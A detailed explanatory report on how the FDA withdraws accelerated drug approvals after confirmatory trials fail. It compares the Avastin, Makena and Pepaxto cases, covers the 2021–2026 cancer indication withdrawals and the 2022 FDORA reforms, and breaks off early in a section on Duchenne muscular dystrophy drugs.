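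FDA set aside up to two hours of the hearing for members of the public, and women who believed that Avastin was keeping them alive pleaded with the agency not to withdraw the breast cancer indication. Their experience couldn't show that Avastin was the reason they had done well, because some women with metastatic breast cancer live for years on chemotherapy alone. If a minority did benefit greatly from the drug, a trial could in principle identify them, and FDA could then limit the indication to them. According to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*, the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the indication instead of narrowing it because Genentech hadn't identified any group of women for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

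At the hearing on 28 and 29 June 2011, the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, R&D World reports. FDA read its rules as requiring advisers from the same standing committee that had already voted 12 to 1 against Avastin, so Genentech was unlikely to get a different answer.

Hamburg announced the withdrawal on 18 November 2011, and it took effect the same day. She concluded that women taking Avastin for breast cancer risked life-threatening side effects without proof that it lengthened or improved their lives, or delayed tumour growth enough to justify those risks. KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer* quotes her as saying that the drug had "no benefit to breast cancer patients that would justify its risks".

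### What doctors did after the decision

Doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer. It remained on the market for colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for uses FDA hasn't approved. But Genentech could no longer promote it for breast cancer.

The breast cancer charity Breastcancer.org noted in *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin* (2011) that a national network of cancer centres had voted in July to keep supporting the treatment in its guidelines. The vote came after the hearing that had gone badly for Genentech, so these specialists knew what FDA's advisers thought and disagreed. Insurers often consult such guidelines when deciding whether to pay for an off-label use. Patients could therefore still receive Avastin for breast cancer after FDA removed the indication, if their doctors believed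 in it and their insurers agreed to pay.

Pink Sheet's *How to Withdraw a Drug* points out that the 11 months of proceedings also gave Genentech time to prepare for off-label status. The company said it wouldn't appeal and would run a new breast cancer study. It had lost the breast cancer approval but could still sell Avastin for several other uses.

### Makena's two trials

Makena's owners had more to lose, because the drug was approved for only one use. It is a weekly injection of a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 for women pregnant with one baby who had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth (before 37 weeks).

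The approval relied on a single trial, known as the Meis trial after its lead researcher. The confirmatory trial was PROLONG. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the drug centre's written case for the hearing, gives the results of both. Each pair of percentages in the table lists the Makena group first, then the placebo group.

| | Meis trial | PROLONG |
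|---|---|---|
| Years | 1999–2002 | 2009–2018 |
| Women | 463 | 1,708 |
| Location | 19 American university centres | Nine countries; 61% of the women in Russia or Ukraine, 23% in the US |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% vs 55% | 23% vs 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% vs 31% | 11% vs 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% vs 20% | 5% vs 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 12% vs 17% (not statistically significant) | 5.4% vs 5.2% |

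The Meis trial found a large benefit from Makena, but its placebo group did surprisingly badly. The researchers had expected 37% of untreated women to deliver before 37 weeks and hoped that the drug would bring this down to 25%. Instead, 55% of the women on placebo delivered early, and 37% of the women on Makena did, about the rate the researchers had expected without treatment. Perhaps these women were at unusually high risk and the drug helped them a lot, or perhaps the placebo group was unlucky and the drug did little. The researchers also stopped the trial early, when the results from 351 women looked good, and trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the benefit.

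FDA knew about these problems. In 2006 its advisers voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks wasn't an adequate surrogate for the baby's health. A birth at 36 weeks is much less dangerous than one at 27, and nobody understood the causes of preterm labour well enough to be sure that prolonging a pregnancy would help. If something harmful in the womb triggers the labour, keeping the baby there longer could do more harm. FDA relied on this surrogate only on the third application, after new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks also do worse than babies born at term.

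PROLONG was supposed to settle whether Makena prevents early births and whether this helps babies. Its two main outcomes were birth before 35 weeks and a combined measure of death and serious complications in the newborn. The trial found no significant difference in either, or in births before 37 weeks, the outcome on which FDA had based the approval.

### Did the two trials study different women?

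Covis's main defence was that PROLONG had enrolled the wrong women. It argued that the women in the Meis trial were at much higher risk, since 55% of the placebo group gave birth preterm, against 22% in PROLONG. The Meis women were more often Black and differed in education, marital status and drug or alcohol use during pregnancy. Only 2% of the women in PROLONG had a short cervix, a known danger sign. Covis also doubted that clinics in Russia and Ukraine had dated the women's earlier pregnancies properly. If they had not, some of the women might never have had a preterm birth.

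FDA accepted that the groups differed in risk, but a drug doesn't necessarily work better in women at higher risk. Suppose a drug prevents a third of preterm births. It would cut the rate from 45% to 30% in a high-risk group and from 21% to 14% in a lower-risk one. The second reduction is smaller, but a large trial should still detect it. FDA calculated that PROLONG had a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in births before 37 weeks, even at the low rate in its placebo group. Lower risk alone therefore can't explain the result. For Covis's explanation to hold, the drug had to work only in a particular kind of woman, who was common in the Meis trial and rare in PROLONG.

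The results of the Meis trial make this unlikely. The drug appeared to work in most of the groups examined there, and the effect was no greater in Black women or in women whose earlier baby had arrived before 34 weeks than in other women. If Makena helped the lower-risk women in the Meis trial, it should have helped similar women in PROLONG, but it didn't. FDA also found no benefit in any group within PROLONG, including the Americans.

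There are also reasons to doubt the claim that the women in PROLONG were at low risk. Both trials had nearly the same entry rules, and the share of women whose qualifying preterm birth had come before 34 weeks was similar, at 61% in the Meis trial and 57.5% in PROLONG. Other American studies suggest that around a fifth of women with one preterm birth have another, which is close to PROLONG's 22% and far below the Meis trial's 55%. If either trial was unrepresentative of the women who would take Makena, it was probably the Meis trial, which FDA had used to approve the drug.

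FDA's case has some weak points, though. PROLONG included only 391 American women, and about a third of them would have been on placebo. A trial of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit, so the lack of an effect among Americans doesn't prove much. Comparisons between groups in the 463-woman Meis trial are even less reliable. FDA also stressed that the plausible ranges for the drug's effect in the two trials don't overlap (a reduction of 16% to 46% in births before 37 weeks in the Meis trial, against anything from a 12% reduction to a 28% increase in PROLONG). This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it is also what we would expect if the two sets of women really did respond differently.

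The defence is hard to believe because other evidence supports PROLONG's result rather than the Meis trial's. Three randomized trials in other women at high risk, such as those expecting more than one baby, found no benefit, and neither did the observational studies that FDA reviewed.

Covis's attempts to find the women who benefited were weaker than its general argument. In one analysis, it defined "high risk" partly by selecting trial sites based on how often women on placebo had delivered early. Suppose a useless drug is tested at 40 hospitals. At some of them, many women on placebo will deliver early by chance. If the company selects those hospitals, the women on the drug will look better by comparison. At the hearing, Covis presented a group of 87 of the 1,708 women and measured the benefit in a way the trial hadn't planned. FDA tried one of Covis's analyses of high-risk women on a similar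 group from the Meis trial and didn't get the same result. Covis described this work as "hypothesis generating".

None of this proves Makena is useless. One adviser at the hearing, Dr. Ellenberg, said the evidence had put everyone "back to square zero". Another abstained because she thought nobody could say it didn't work. But the company had to show the drug worked, and by 2022 it had one strange positive trial and a much bigger negative one.

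### From the failed trial to the withdrawal

PROLONG's results came out in 2019. On 29 October that year, FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit to babies, and 13 to 3 that the two trials together didn't provide substantial evidence that Makena prevented preterm birth. But they voted only 9 to 7 to take it off the market, according to KevinMD's *Depriving women of this drug is good public health* (2022), an opinion piece in favour of removal. So at least four advisers thought the evidence was inadequate but didn't vote to withdraw the drug.

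Preterm birth is a leading cause of infant death, and Makena was the only approved drug for preventing it. Preterm birth is more common among Black women, and several groups argued that it would be wrong to remove the drug based on a trial conducted mostly among white women in Europe. Medical societies still recommended using the drug, or at least considering it.

The drug centre waited almost another year before proposing Makena's withdrawal, on 5 October 2020. The company asked for a hearing nine days later and submitted its evidence on 4 December, after an extension. FDA granted the hearing in August 2021 and held it online from 17 to 19 October 2022. In the meantime, Petersen (2022) reported in *A drug for pregnant women doesn't work, according to the FDA* that the company was still selling the drug.

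At the hearing, Covis proposed to limit Makena to high-risk women while it ran another trial. It argued that recruiting for the trial would be easier if the drug stayed approved, and warned that without an approved product, women would turn to pharmacies that mix the drug under looser manufacturing standards. It also named the blood pressure drug midodrine and the lung cancer drug Iressa as drugs that FDA had left on the market after failed trials. Iressa is a poor example, since it lost its original approval in 2012, nine years after gaining it.

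Contrary to Covis, FDA thought that keeping Makena on the market would make it harder to recruit for a new trial, since few women would risk a placebo while their doctors could prescribe Makena. The committee's patient representative said that she would have found a way to get the drug. The PROLONG trial had already had this problem, enrolling most of its American women before the 2011 approval and then having to rely on other countries. FDA expected a new trial to take about ten years, so Makena could have spent 20 years on the market without proof that it worked.

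Witten agreed that a trial would be harder with the drug on sale, but thought FDA should instead decide by weighing the drug's benefits against its risks, which included blood clots and depression. She found no benefit. She also doubted that compounded versions would become more common. Use had already fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published, so many doctors had made up their minds without waiting for FDA. More than half of the use continued, however, and approval presumably reassured those doctors and patients.

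The advisers voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG hadn't confirmed the benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence didn't show Makena to be effective. They then voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during a new study. Three years before, the earlier committee had split 9 to 7 with the same two main trials to consider. Some of the members had since changed, and the later committee was asked a more pointed question, about leaving the drug on sale while the company looked for evidence. One member said that keeping it would imply that FDA had seen a large study, found no benefit and allowed the drug to stay anyway.

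Covis agreed to withdraw Makena only in March 2023, after Witten had recommended withdrawal. It asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, as Pink Sheet's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reports. A full course of Makena takes about that long, and Covis wanted women already taking it to be able to finish. The drug centre preferred a formal order, partly to make sure that the eight generic versions were withdrawn too. The commissioner, Robert Califf, and the chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, refused the delay. BioPharma Dive quotes them as saying that there was too little evidence of effectiveness "to balance any level of risk". The approval ended on 6 April 2023, more than 12 years after FDA granted it and about four years after PROLONG failed.

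Fortune (2023) called Makena's withdrawal the first time FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. Avastin was not an earlier case, because Hamburg had removed one indication and left the drug on sale. Makena and its generics could no longer be sold lawfully.

### Why one appeal took 11 months and the other 30

The dates in the two official records show where the extra time went.

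| Stage | Avastin | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's proposal to the company's evidence | 1 month | 2 months |
| Company's evidence to FDA granting the hearing | 5 weeks | 8½ months |
| Granting the hearing to holding it | 4 months | 14 months |
| End of the hearing to the decision | Under 5 months | 5½ months |
| Total | 11 months | 30 months |

Makena's withdrawal took 19 months longer than Avastin's, and about 17 of those months fell between the company's submission of its evidence and the opening of the hearing. The company's deadlines explain almost none of the difference, and the commissioner took about as long to decide in both cases. If FDA had brought Makena to a hearing as quickly as Avastin, Makena's approval would probably have ended in late 2021.

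The case against Makena was clearer than the case against Avastin, so the strength of the evidence can't explain the gap. Avastin at least delayed tumour growth in its confirmatory trials, while Makena had no measurable effect in PROLONG. Both sides at the Makena hearing agreed that PROLONG had failed to confirm the benefit.

Part of the explanation is how FDA ran the two cases. For Avastin, it appointed a presiding officer within weeks, made the sides agree on the basic facts and refused to discuss other drugs. For Makena, Witten spent more than a year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions and putting together a committee, for which she asked both sides what expertise was needed and asked medical societies for names. This may have produced a better hearing, and it certainly left the committee less open to the complaint that it had already made up its mind, but Makena stayed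 on sale the whole time. Woodcock's withdrawal from the case probably added some delay, and FDA was also dealing with the pandemic.

The companies' incentives also differed. Genentech could lose the breast cancer indication and still sell Avastin for other cancers, and for breast cancer when doctors chose to prescribe it. Makena's owners stood to lose the whole product, which gave them a strong reason to contest each point. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug meant to prevent premature births should be removed from market* (2022) reports that speakers at the hearing criticised them for raising the price aggressively and spending heavily on promotion.

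The right to a hearing wasn't the only cause of delay. FDA took 13 months to propose withdrawing Avastin's indication after it received the trial results, longer than the whole appeal took. For Makena, it took roughly a year and a half after the results came out. Neither company could prolong a proceeding during that time because FDA hadn't started one, though it could have done so whenever it was ready.

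## The review of unconfirmed cancer approvals since 2021

FDA took more than a year to open its cases against Avastin and Makena, and it opened none against many other drugs. By 2020, several cancer indications had stayed on drug labels long after their confirmatory trials failed. Late that year, the agency's cancer office began asking companies to withdraw these indications, and nearly all agreed. Congress strengthened FDA's powers in December 2022, and the first company to resist under the new law lost its approval in under eight months.

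### Dangling approvals

FDA staff use the term "dangling" accelerated approval, defined on the website of the agency's *Project Confirm* as an approval whose confirmatory trial did not verify the clinical benefit but whose marketing authorization continues. Project Confirm, a programme of FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence, publishes lists of pending, converted and withdrawn cancer indications.

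The FDA may let a dangling indication stay if patients still lack good treatments and the failed trial can be explained. The company then has to complete another trial. The explanation can be sound, because a drug that adds nothing at an earlier stage of the cancer, where existing treatments work better, might still help patients who have run out of options.

But the wait starts over if FDA accepts a second trial after the first one fails. Roche's immunotherapy Tecentriq got accelerated approval for advanced bladder cancer in May 2016, and in 2017 its confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. FDA accepted a different trial as a replacement. Tecentriq stayed on sale for bladder cancer for almost four years after the first trial failed, until Roche gave up the indication in March 2021. At that point, survival results from the replacement trial still hadn't been reported.

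A dangling approval does limited damage to competing drugs because FDA doesn't count a drug with accelerated approval as an "available therapy" for that disease. A rival can still apply by the same route on the grounds that patients have no proven treatment. Patients who take an ineffective drug, and whoever pays for it, lose the most.

### Four withdrawals and a three-day meeting

Bristol Myers Squibb announced on 29 December 2020 that it would withdraw Opdivo's indication for small cell lung cancer. Within ten weeks, AstraZeneca had withdrawn an indication for Imfinzi, Merck had withdrawn one for Keytruda, and Roche had withdrawn the bladder cancer indication for Tecentriq. All four drugs are checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) reports that each company said it had consulted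 the FDA as part of an industry-wide review. An FDA spokesperson confirmed the review but wouldn't discuss its scope or what had prompted it.

In all four cases a confirmatory trial had failed to show that patients lived longer. The results for Keytruda and Imfinzi were about a year old. Both of Opdivo's trials had failed in 2018, the year the indication was approved, but it had stayed on the label for about two more years.

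FDA then took six more checkpoint inhibitor indications to its cancer advisers, who met over three days in late April 2021. The Pharma Letter's *Mood music changes as FDA gets tough on early I-O nods* (2021) reports that the panel backed Tecentriq's approvals over the first two days but voted against a Keytruda indication and an Opdivo indication on the third.

| Drug and cancer | Panel's advice | Outcome |
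|---|---|---|
| Tecentriq, breast | Keep | Withdrawn October 2021 |
| Tecentriq, bladder (first treatment) | Keep | Withdrawn December 2022 |
| Keytruda, bladder (first treatment) | Keep | Still approved |
| Keytruda, liver | Keep | Still approved |
| Keytruda, stomach | End | Withdrawn February 2022 |
| Opdivo, liver | End | Withdrawn July 2021 |

Both indications that the panel rejected were withdrawn within ten months. Roche also withdrew the two Tecentriq indications that the panel had supported, so the panel's vote did not decide those cases. Keytruda's two surviving indications are on neither FDA's withdrawn list nor its pending list, which means the agency has converted them to regular approval.

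### Why most companies agreed

These companies had little to lose, because Opdivo, Keytruda, Imfinzi and Tecentriq all had other approved uses and doctors could go on prescribing them off-label. That is the usual explanation, but Avastin also had other approved uses, and Genentech, which Roche owns, still fought for eleven months to keep its breast cancer indication. Ten years later, Roche gave up three Tecentriq indications without a hearing.

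Roche said that new treatments had changed the care of bladder cancer and that it was respecting the principles of accelerated approval. The new treatments probably mattered, because a company defending an indication has to argue that patients need the drug, which is hard once better drugs are on sale. A large cancer company also has many other applications before the same FDA office, and perhaps it doesn't want to risk goodwill there over a drug that has failed its trial. Genentech's defeat must also have made success look less likely.

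Some companies agreed to withdraw an approval even though they lost the whole product. Bayer withdrew Aliqopa, a lymphoma drug, after its confirmatory trial failed, and waived its right to a hearing. *Accelerated Removal* (Gaffney, 2024) lists 15 accelerated approvals that companies gave up by consent between 2011 and March 2024, and identifies only three that a company contested. One of the 15 was mafenide, the burn treatment that was still pending in January 2022 after a failed trial. Mylan gave it up that November. Makena has also been withdrawn, so midodrine is the only one of the three non-cancer drugs still in that position.

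Companies can still sell a drug while they contest its withdrawal, but the value of doing so depends on how many doctors still prescribe it. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes a research letter in JAMA Oncology on cancer drugs that lost one indication but stayed on sale for another. Use of these drugs fell after the negative trial result. According to the letter, use had "responded quickly to cautionary signals".

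Makena's use had also fallen before FDA acted. If most doctors act on the trial result, a company that fights to keep its indication is protecting sales that are already falling, and a late withdrawal does less harm than the delay suggests. The delay still does some harm, because patients whose doctors don't follow trial news rely on FDA to act.

### Counting the withdrawals

In May 2026, FDA's *Withdrawn* list had 31 cancer indications. Eight are dated before 2021 and 23 are dated 2021 or later. Kaltenboeck and colleagues split the total into 6 and 25, which matches the list only if they divided it at the start of 2020.

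Five more indications were withdrawn between the end of April and the end of September 2026, bringing the total to 36. The earliest was Xpovio's use in an aggressive lymphoma, which BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) calls the first cancer withdrawal since 2024. Xpovio remains approved for multiple myeloma. Tazverik lost two indications in June, and Krazati and Zepzelca lost one each in September.

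| Year of withdrawal | Cancer indications |
|---|---|
| 1992–2010 | 0 |
| 2011–2013 | 6 |
| 2014–2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7 |
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 0 |
| 2026, to 30 September | 5 |

Avastin's withdrawal in November 2011 is the earliest on the list, nearly 19 years after the programme began. There were no withdrawals for more than six years after October 2013. Withdrawals surged from 2021 to 2024, partly because of a backlog. Five of the 23 indications withdrawn in those years had been on the label for more than seven years, including one for the lymphoma drug Istodax that had been there for ten. Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counts 20 indications that companies agreed to withdraw in the two years from December 2020. Almost all were for cancer drugs whose trials had failed or never finished.

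The lack of withdrawals in 2025 has two possible explanations. FDA may have run out of failed approvals to remove, or its cancer office may have lost the capacity to pursue them. *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a review by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, cites a report that FDA's advisory committee meetings fell by 65% while the office was losing its leaders. The 2026 withdrawals fit the first explanation better, because most of them followed trial results from the same year and were not left over from earlier.

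The dates on the list also run late because FDA adds an indication only when it publishes an official notice or updates the label, which can be months after the company has agreed to withdraw it. For example, Oncology Pipeline's *Lumakras is the next test of FDA's hardening stance* dates Takeda's withdrawal of the lung cancer drug Exkivity to October 2023, while FDA's list gives July 2024.

The review mostly concerned cancer drugs, but other drugs have since lost approval too. Andexxa, which reverses the effect of certain blood thinners, lost its approval in December 2025, more than seven years after the FDA granted it. In its later trial, 14.6% of patients on Andexxa developed blood clots, compared with 6.9% of those on usual care.

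### Aduhelm and the 2022 law

While the cancer office was clearing its backlog, another part of FDA made the programme much more controversial by approving Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline, and FDA's advisers had opposed approval. In June 2021 the agency approved it anyway, accepting the fall in amyloid as a surrogate for clinical benefit, and gave Biogen about nine years to confirm that benefit.

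Biogen gave up Aduhelm and stopped its confirmatory trial, so nobody knows whether the drug worked. The approval ended in November 2024. FDA had already converted the approval of Leqembi, another drug that removes amyloid, to a traditional one after a trial confirmed its benefit, so amyloid removal may have had some value as a surrogate. In FDA's records, the end of Aduhelm's approval looks much like that of a drug that failed its trial.

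The inspector general of the US health department later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, according to IntuitionLabs. In some cases FDA had relied on analyses the company hadn't planned in advance, or had approved a drug despite the doubts of its own reviewers or advisers. These concerns were about how drugs are approved, but in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) of December 2022, Congress left the "reasonably likely" standard alone and focused on what happens after approval.

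FDORA introduced the 180-day progress reports, which FDA must publish, and ended the requirement for a public hearing before a withdrawal. By the day of approval, FDA must now set conditions for the confirmatory trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, and it can require the trial to have started by then.

FDA has always been able to withdraw an approval if a company doesn't pursue its trial with "due diligence", but it had never defined the phrase. Under these conditions, a company that misses an enrolment target now fails a test FDA set in advance, so the agency can act without waiting for a trial that may never finish. This could help with approvals whose trials are overdue, which a rule about failed trials doesn't cover. FDA hasn't yet won a contested case on this ground, since Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto had all failed their trials.

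FDA has used its new power over the timing of confirmatory trials when deciding whether to approve a drug. In March 2024 it refused to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab for two uses, and the company said the only reason was the timetable of its confirmatory trials. Regeneron had begun the dose-finding part of the programme but not the part that would test the drug's benefit. Pink Sheet's *Fighting Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Hinders Other Sponsors' Applications, FDA’s Pazdur Says* describes this as probably the first refusal of its kind.

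Richard Pazdur, who then headed the cancer office, told companies in April 2024 that they should have expected this after more than a decade of warnings, and that a lack of money was no excuse. He allowed for flexibility if patients had no alternative. The next year, FDA approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome before its maker could pay for a trial, which suggests that other parts of the agency are more lenient about funding.

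FDORA required FDA to publish draft guidance for companies on the new withdrawal procedure by 29 June 2024, but the agency published it five months late, on 5 December. Under the draft, FDA won't consider accelerated approval for a drug if a proper trial of its clinical benefit isn't feasible (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Accelerated approval*). A second draft, published in January 2025, covers when a trial counts as under way.

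### Pepaxto and the faster procedure

Pepaxto, made by the Swedish company Oncopeptides, was the first test of the new procedure. FDA approved it on 26 February 2021 for people with multiple myeloma who had already had at least four treatments, based on the tumour response rate in a single-arm trial. The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, compared Pepaxto with a standard treatment and had produced data by May 2021, ten weeks after the approval. Pepaxto didn't delay the disease's progression as planned, and more patients died on it than on the standard treatment.

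FDA warned doctors in July 2021. In October, days before FDA's advisers were due to discuss the drug, Oncopeptides agreed to withdraw it. The company was able to change its mind in January 2022 because FDA hadn't yet published the official notice, so the approval was still legally in force. Pazdur blamed an "arcane" bureaucratic process for the gap. Oncopeptides never put the drug back on sale, but FDA had to start again. Its advisers voted 14 to 2 in September 2022 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023.

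Gaffney's dates show how the procedure then ran.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| FDA notifies the company and explains its reasons | 7 July 2023 | |
| Company files a written appeal | 4 August | 28 |
| FDA names an official to decide the appeal | 9 August | 5 |
| FDA answers the appeal | 8 September | 30 |
| Company replies | 19 September | 11 |
| Company and FDA meet | 2 October | 13 |
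| Official orders the withdrawal | 23 February 2024 | 144 |

The official was Peter Marks, who ran FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products and had played no part in approving Pepaxto. FDA received only four public comments, and it didn't need to reconvene its advisers because they had already voted on the drug.

The procedure took seven and a half months, compared with 30 for Makena. Nearly all of the time saved came from dropping the hearing. The final decision came 144 days after the last meeting, about as long as it took after the hearings for Avastin and Makena. That wait made up more than 60% of the total time. FDORA sets no deadline for this step or any other.

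The new law probably isn't the only reason Pepaxto was withdrawn faster than Makena. Gaffney notes that the pandemic was over, that FDA's reviewers remembered Pepaxto, which they had approved two years earlier, and that Pepaxto, unlike Makena, had no public campaign behind it. Oncopeptides also had no sales to protect. A company still earning money from its drug might make fuller use of the several steps the law allows.

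Most of the delay came before the withdrawal procedure began. FDA had the OCEAN data for 26 months before it proposed withdrawal, including more than nine months after its advisers voted. Oncopeptides' change of mind explains some of this, but the agency took even longer to open this case than it had for Avastin or Makena. FDORA does not speed up that stage.

### What a contested case costs FDA

Pazdur told the same audience in April 2024 that even the faster procedure had been "very arduous", with dozens of meetings inside FDA and with the company. He called the company's resistance "tremendously resource wasteful". He argued that because FDA has a fixed number of reviewers, time spent on a failed drug delays the review of other companies' drugs.

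He gave no estimate of the hours involved, and he was speaking to drug companies that he wanted to discourage from fighting. But his basic point is hard to dispute. The people who work on withdrawals also review new drugs, and nobody outside the agency waits for a withdrawal the way a company waits for an approval. FDA therefore has a reason to delay a case it would probably win, and a company that knows this can bargain for more time.

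The system therefore depends heavily on companies agreeing to withdraw. Of the 36 cancer indications withdrawn so far, only Avastin's and Pepaxto's went to a contested decision. If a third of the 23 company decisions to withdraw between 2021 and 2024 had gone the other way, FDA would have had seven or eight contested cases instead of one.

Still, a company needs some way to challenge a mistake, and both Oncopeptides and Makena's owner argued that at least a narrower group of patients should keep access to the drug. Oncopeptides had a weak case for Pepaxto because the trial had raised the possibility that the drug shortened lives. An appeal would be more useful for a drug whose trial was merely inconclusive, but Pazdur's argument about staff time applies there too.

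### Krazati, Tazverik and Zepzelca

In the 2026 withdrawals, the trials had produced results and the companies cooperated. FDA had approved Krazati, combined with the older drug cetuximab, for a genetic type of advanced colorectal cancer in June 2024, after tumours shrank in 34% of patients in a single-arm trial. The confirmatory trial, KRYSTAL-10, compared the combination with chemotherapy in 461 patients at an earlier stage of treatment.

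Tumours shrank in 47% of the patients on Krazati and 16% of those on chemotherapy. But OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) reports that median survival was 21.6 months on Krazati and 21.7 on chemotherapy, and that the cancer got worse after a median of 7.5 and 8.1 months respectively. Slightly more of the Krazati patients were alive after three years (27% against 23%), so a small survival benefit is possible, but the trial couldn't distinguish it from chance.

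FDA removed the indication on 1 September 2026, after 26 months. This was a year before the trial's original completion date of September 2027. Krazati still has accelerated approval for lung cancer.

Tazverik was withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA had given it accelerated approval in 2020 for a rare sarcoma and a slow-growing lymphoma, knowing that about 1.7% of patients developed a new blood cancer. By 6 March 2026, 18 of the 318 patients on Tazverik in the confirmatory trial (5.7%) had developed one, and three of them had died. There were no cases in the comparison group. On 9 March the maker, Ipsen, announced that it would take the drug off the market, and the approval ended on 22 June. A single-arm trial would have had trouble showing that the drug raised the risk, since some lymphoma patients develop a second cancer anyway.

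Zepzelca took much longer. FDA approved it in June 2020 for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after platinum chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. The final report of a confirmatory trial was due by 28 February 2021, according to FDA's *Ongoing* list. The suggested trial, ATLANTIS, combined Zepzelca with another chemotherapy drug, so it didn't test Zepzelca as approved. The date passed without a conversion to full approval, and a new trial, LAGOON, was left to confirm the drug's benefit.

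LAGOON enrolled 724 patients at more than 200 sites. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports the results that the drug's maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced in June 2026.

| Treatment | Patients | Median survival | Serious side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zepzelca alone | 240 | 8.7 months | 35% |
| Lower dose of Zepzelca plus irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months | 62.6% |
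| Topotecan or irinotecan (doctor's choice) | 242 | 10.7 months | 64.4% |

People who took Zepzelca alone, as FDA had approved it, had a median survival two months shorter than those on ordinary chemotherapy. Among the 114 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord, the gap was wider, with a median of 7.1 months on Zepzelca and 10.3 on chemotherapy, but that group is too small to support a firm conclusion. Zepzelca combined with irinotecan did about as well as chemotherapy, but irinotecan was also one of the two drugs used in the comparison group, so the result is not evidence that Zepzelca added anything.

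Zepzelca caused about half as many serious side effects, and some patients might reasonably give up a little survival time for an easier treatment. But its approval implied that the drug was likely to help them, and the trial gave no reason to expect that they would live longer. The results come from the company and have not been peer-reviewed, though this is less of a worry than usual because they count against its own drug.

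In August Jazz said that it would ask FDA to remove the indication, which ended on 30 September 2026, 110 days after the results came out. Jazz could give up this older indication and still sell Zepzelca because FDA had also approved the drug in October 2025 as a maintenance treatment alongside Tecentriq.

FDA and Jazz acted on the result in less than four months, but by then Zepzelca had been available for this use for more than six years, over five of them past the original deadline. An earlier trial could have shortened that period by years, while a faster withdrawal procedure would have shortened it by a few weeks at most.

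### Approvals that remain

In July 2026 FDA's *Ongoing* list had 56 pending cancer indications, at least 17 of which had passed the original completion date for their trials. FDA may already be reviewing results for some of these, so the figure may overstate how many trials are late. Other trials are clearly late. Beleodaq, approved for a rare lymphoma in 2014, and pralatrexate, approved in 2009, share a required trial that may not finish until about 2030.

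In May 2025 FDA's advisers voted 8 to 1 that the confirmatory trial of Columvi, another lymphoma drug, didn't support wider use in the United States, partly because only 25 of the 274 patients were in North America. FDA refused the wider approval but left the 2023 accelerated approval in place while it discusses a new trial with the company. FDA had rejected the argument from Makena's owner that a mostly foreign trial couldn't show that its drug failed in American women. The two positions look inconsistent, but in both cases the company had to supply the proof and FDA held that it hadn't.

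Lumakras is the clearest example of an approval that FDA has chosen to extend. FDA approved Amgen's drug, which targets the same mutation as Krazati, for lung cancer in May 2021, with results due in July 2022. The agency refused to convert the approval to a full one on the evidence Amgen submitted, but it didn't propose withdrawal. At the time, the only other approved drug of this type was Krazati, which was also unconfirmed, so withdrawing Lumakras would have left patients with one unproven option. FDA ordered a new confirmatory trial and set the deadline for February 2028, almost seven years after the approval.

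## Exondys 51 and Elevidys: Duchenne drugs that stayed after late or failed trials

In 2016, boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, had no approved treatment. Sarepta Therapeutics now sells four drugs for them in the United States. The confirmatory evidence for Exondys 51 is more than five years past its original deadline, and Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45 failed their shared trial in 2025. Elevidys, a gene therapy, failed its trial in 2023, but FDA then converted its accelerated approval to a full one and allowed more patients to take it. FDA has since removed only one indication from the four drugs, the use of Elevidys in patients who can no longer walk, because two of them died.

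### Dystrophin as a surrogate

Boys with Duchenne make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres from damage, because their gene for it is faulty. Fat and scar tissue gradually replace their muscle. Most lose the ability to walk at about the start of their teens, and they die of heart or lung failure between their teens and their thirties.

A cell reads a gene's code three letters at a time. In many of these boys, a missing stretch of the gene shifts the reading by a letter or two, so the cell misreads everything after the gap. Exondys 51 (eteplirsen) makes the cell skip another section, exon 51. This lengthens the gap to a multiple of three letters, so the cell reads the rest correctly and can make a shortened dystrophin. According to FDA, about 13% of people with Duchenne have a mutation that suits this drug.

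People with Becker muscular dystrophy, which is milder than Duchenne, naturally make a shortened dystrophin. A drug that produces a similar protein could therefore plausibly slow Duchenne if it produces enough.

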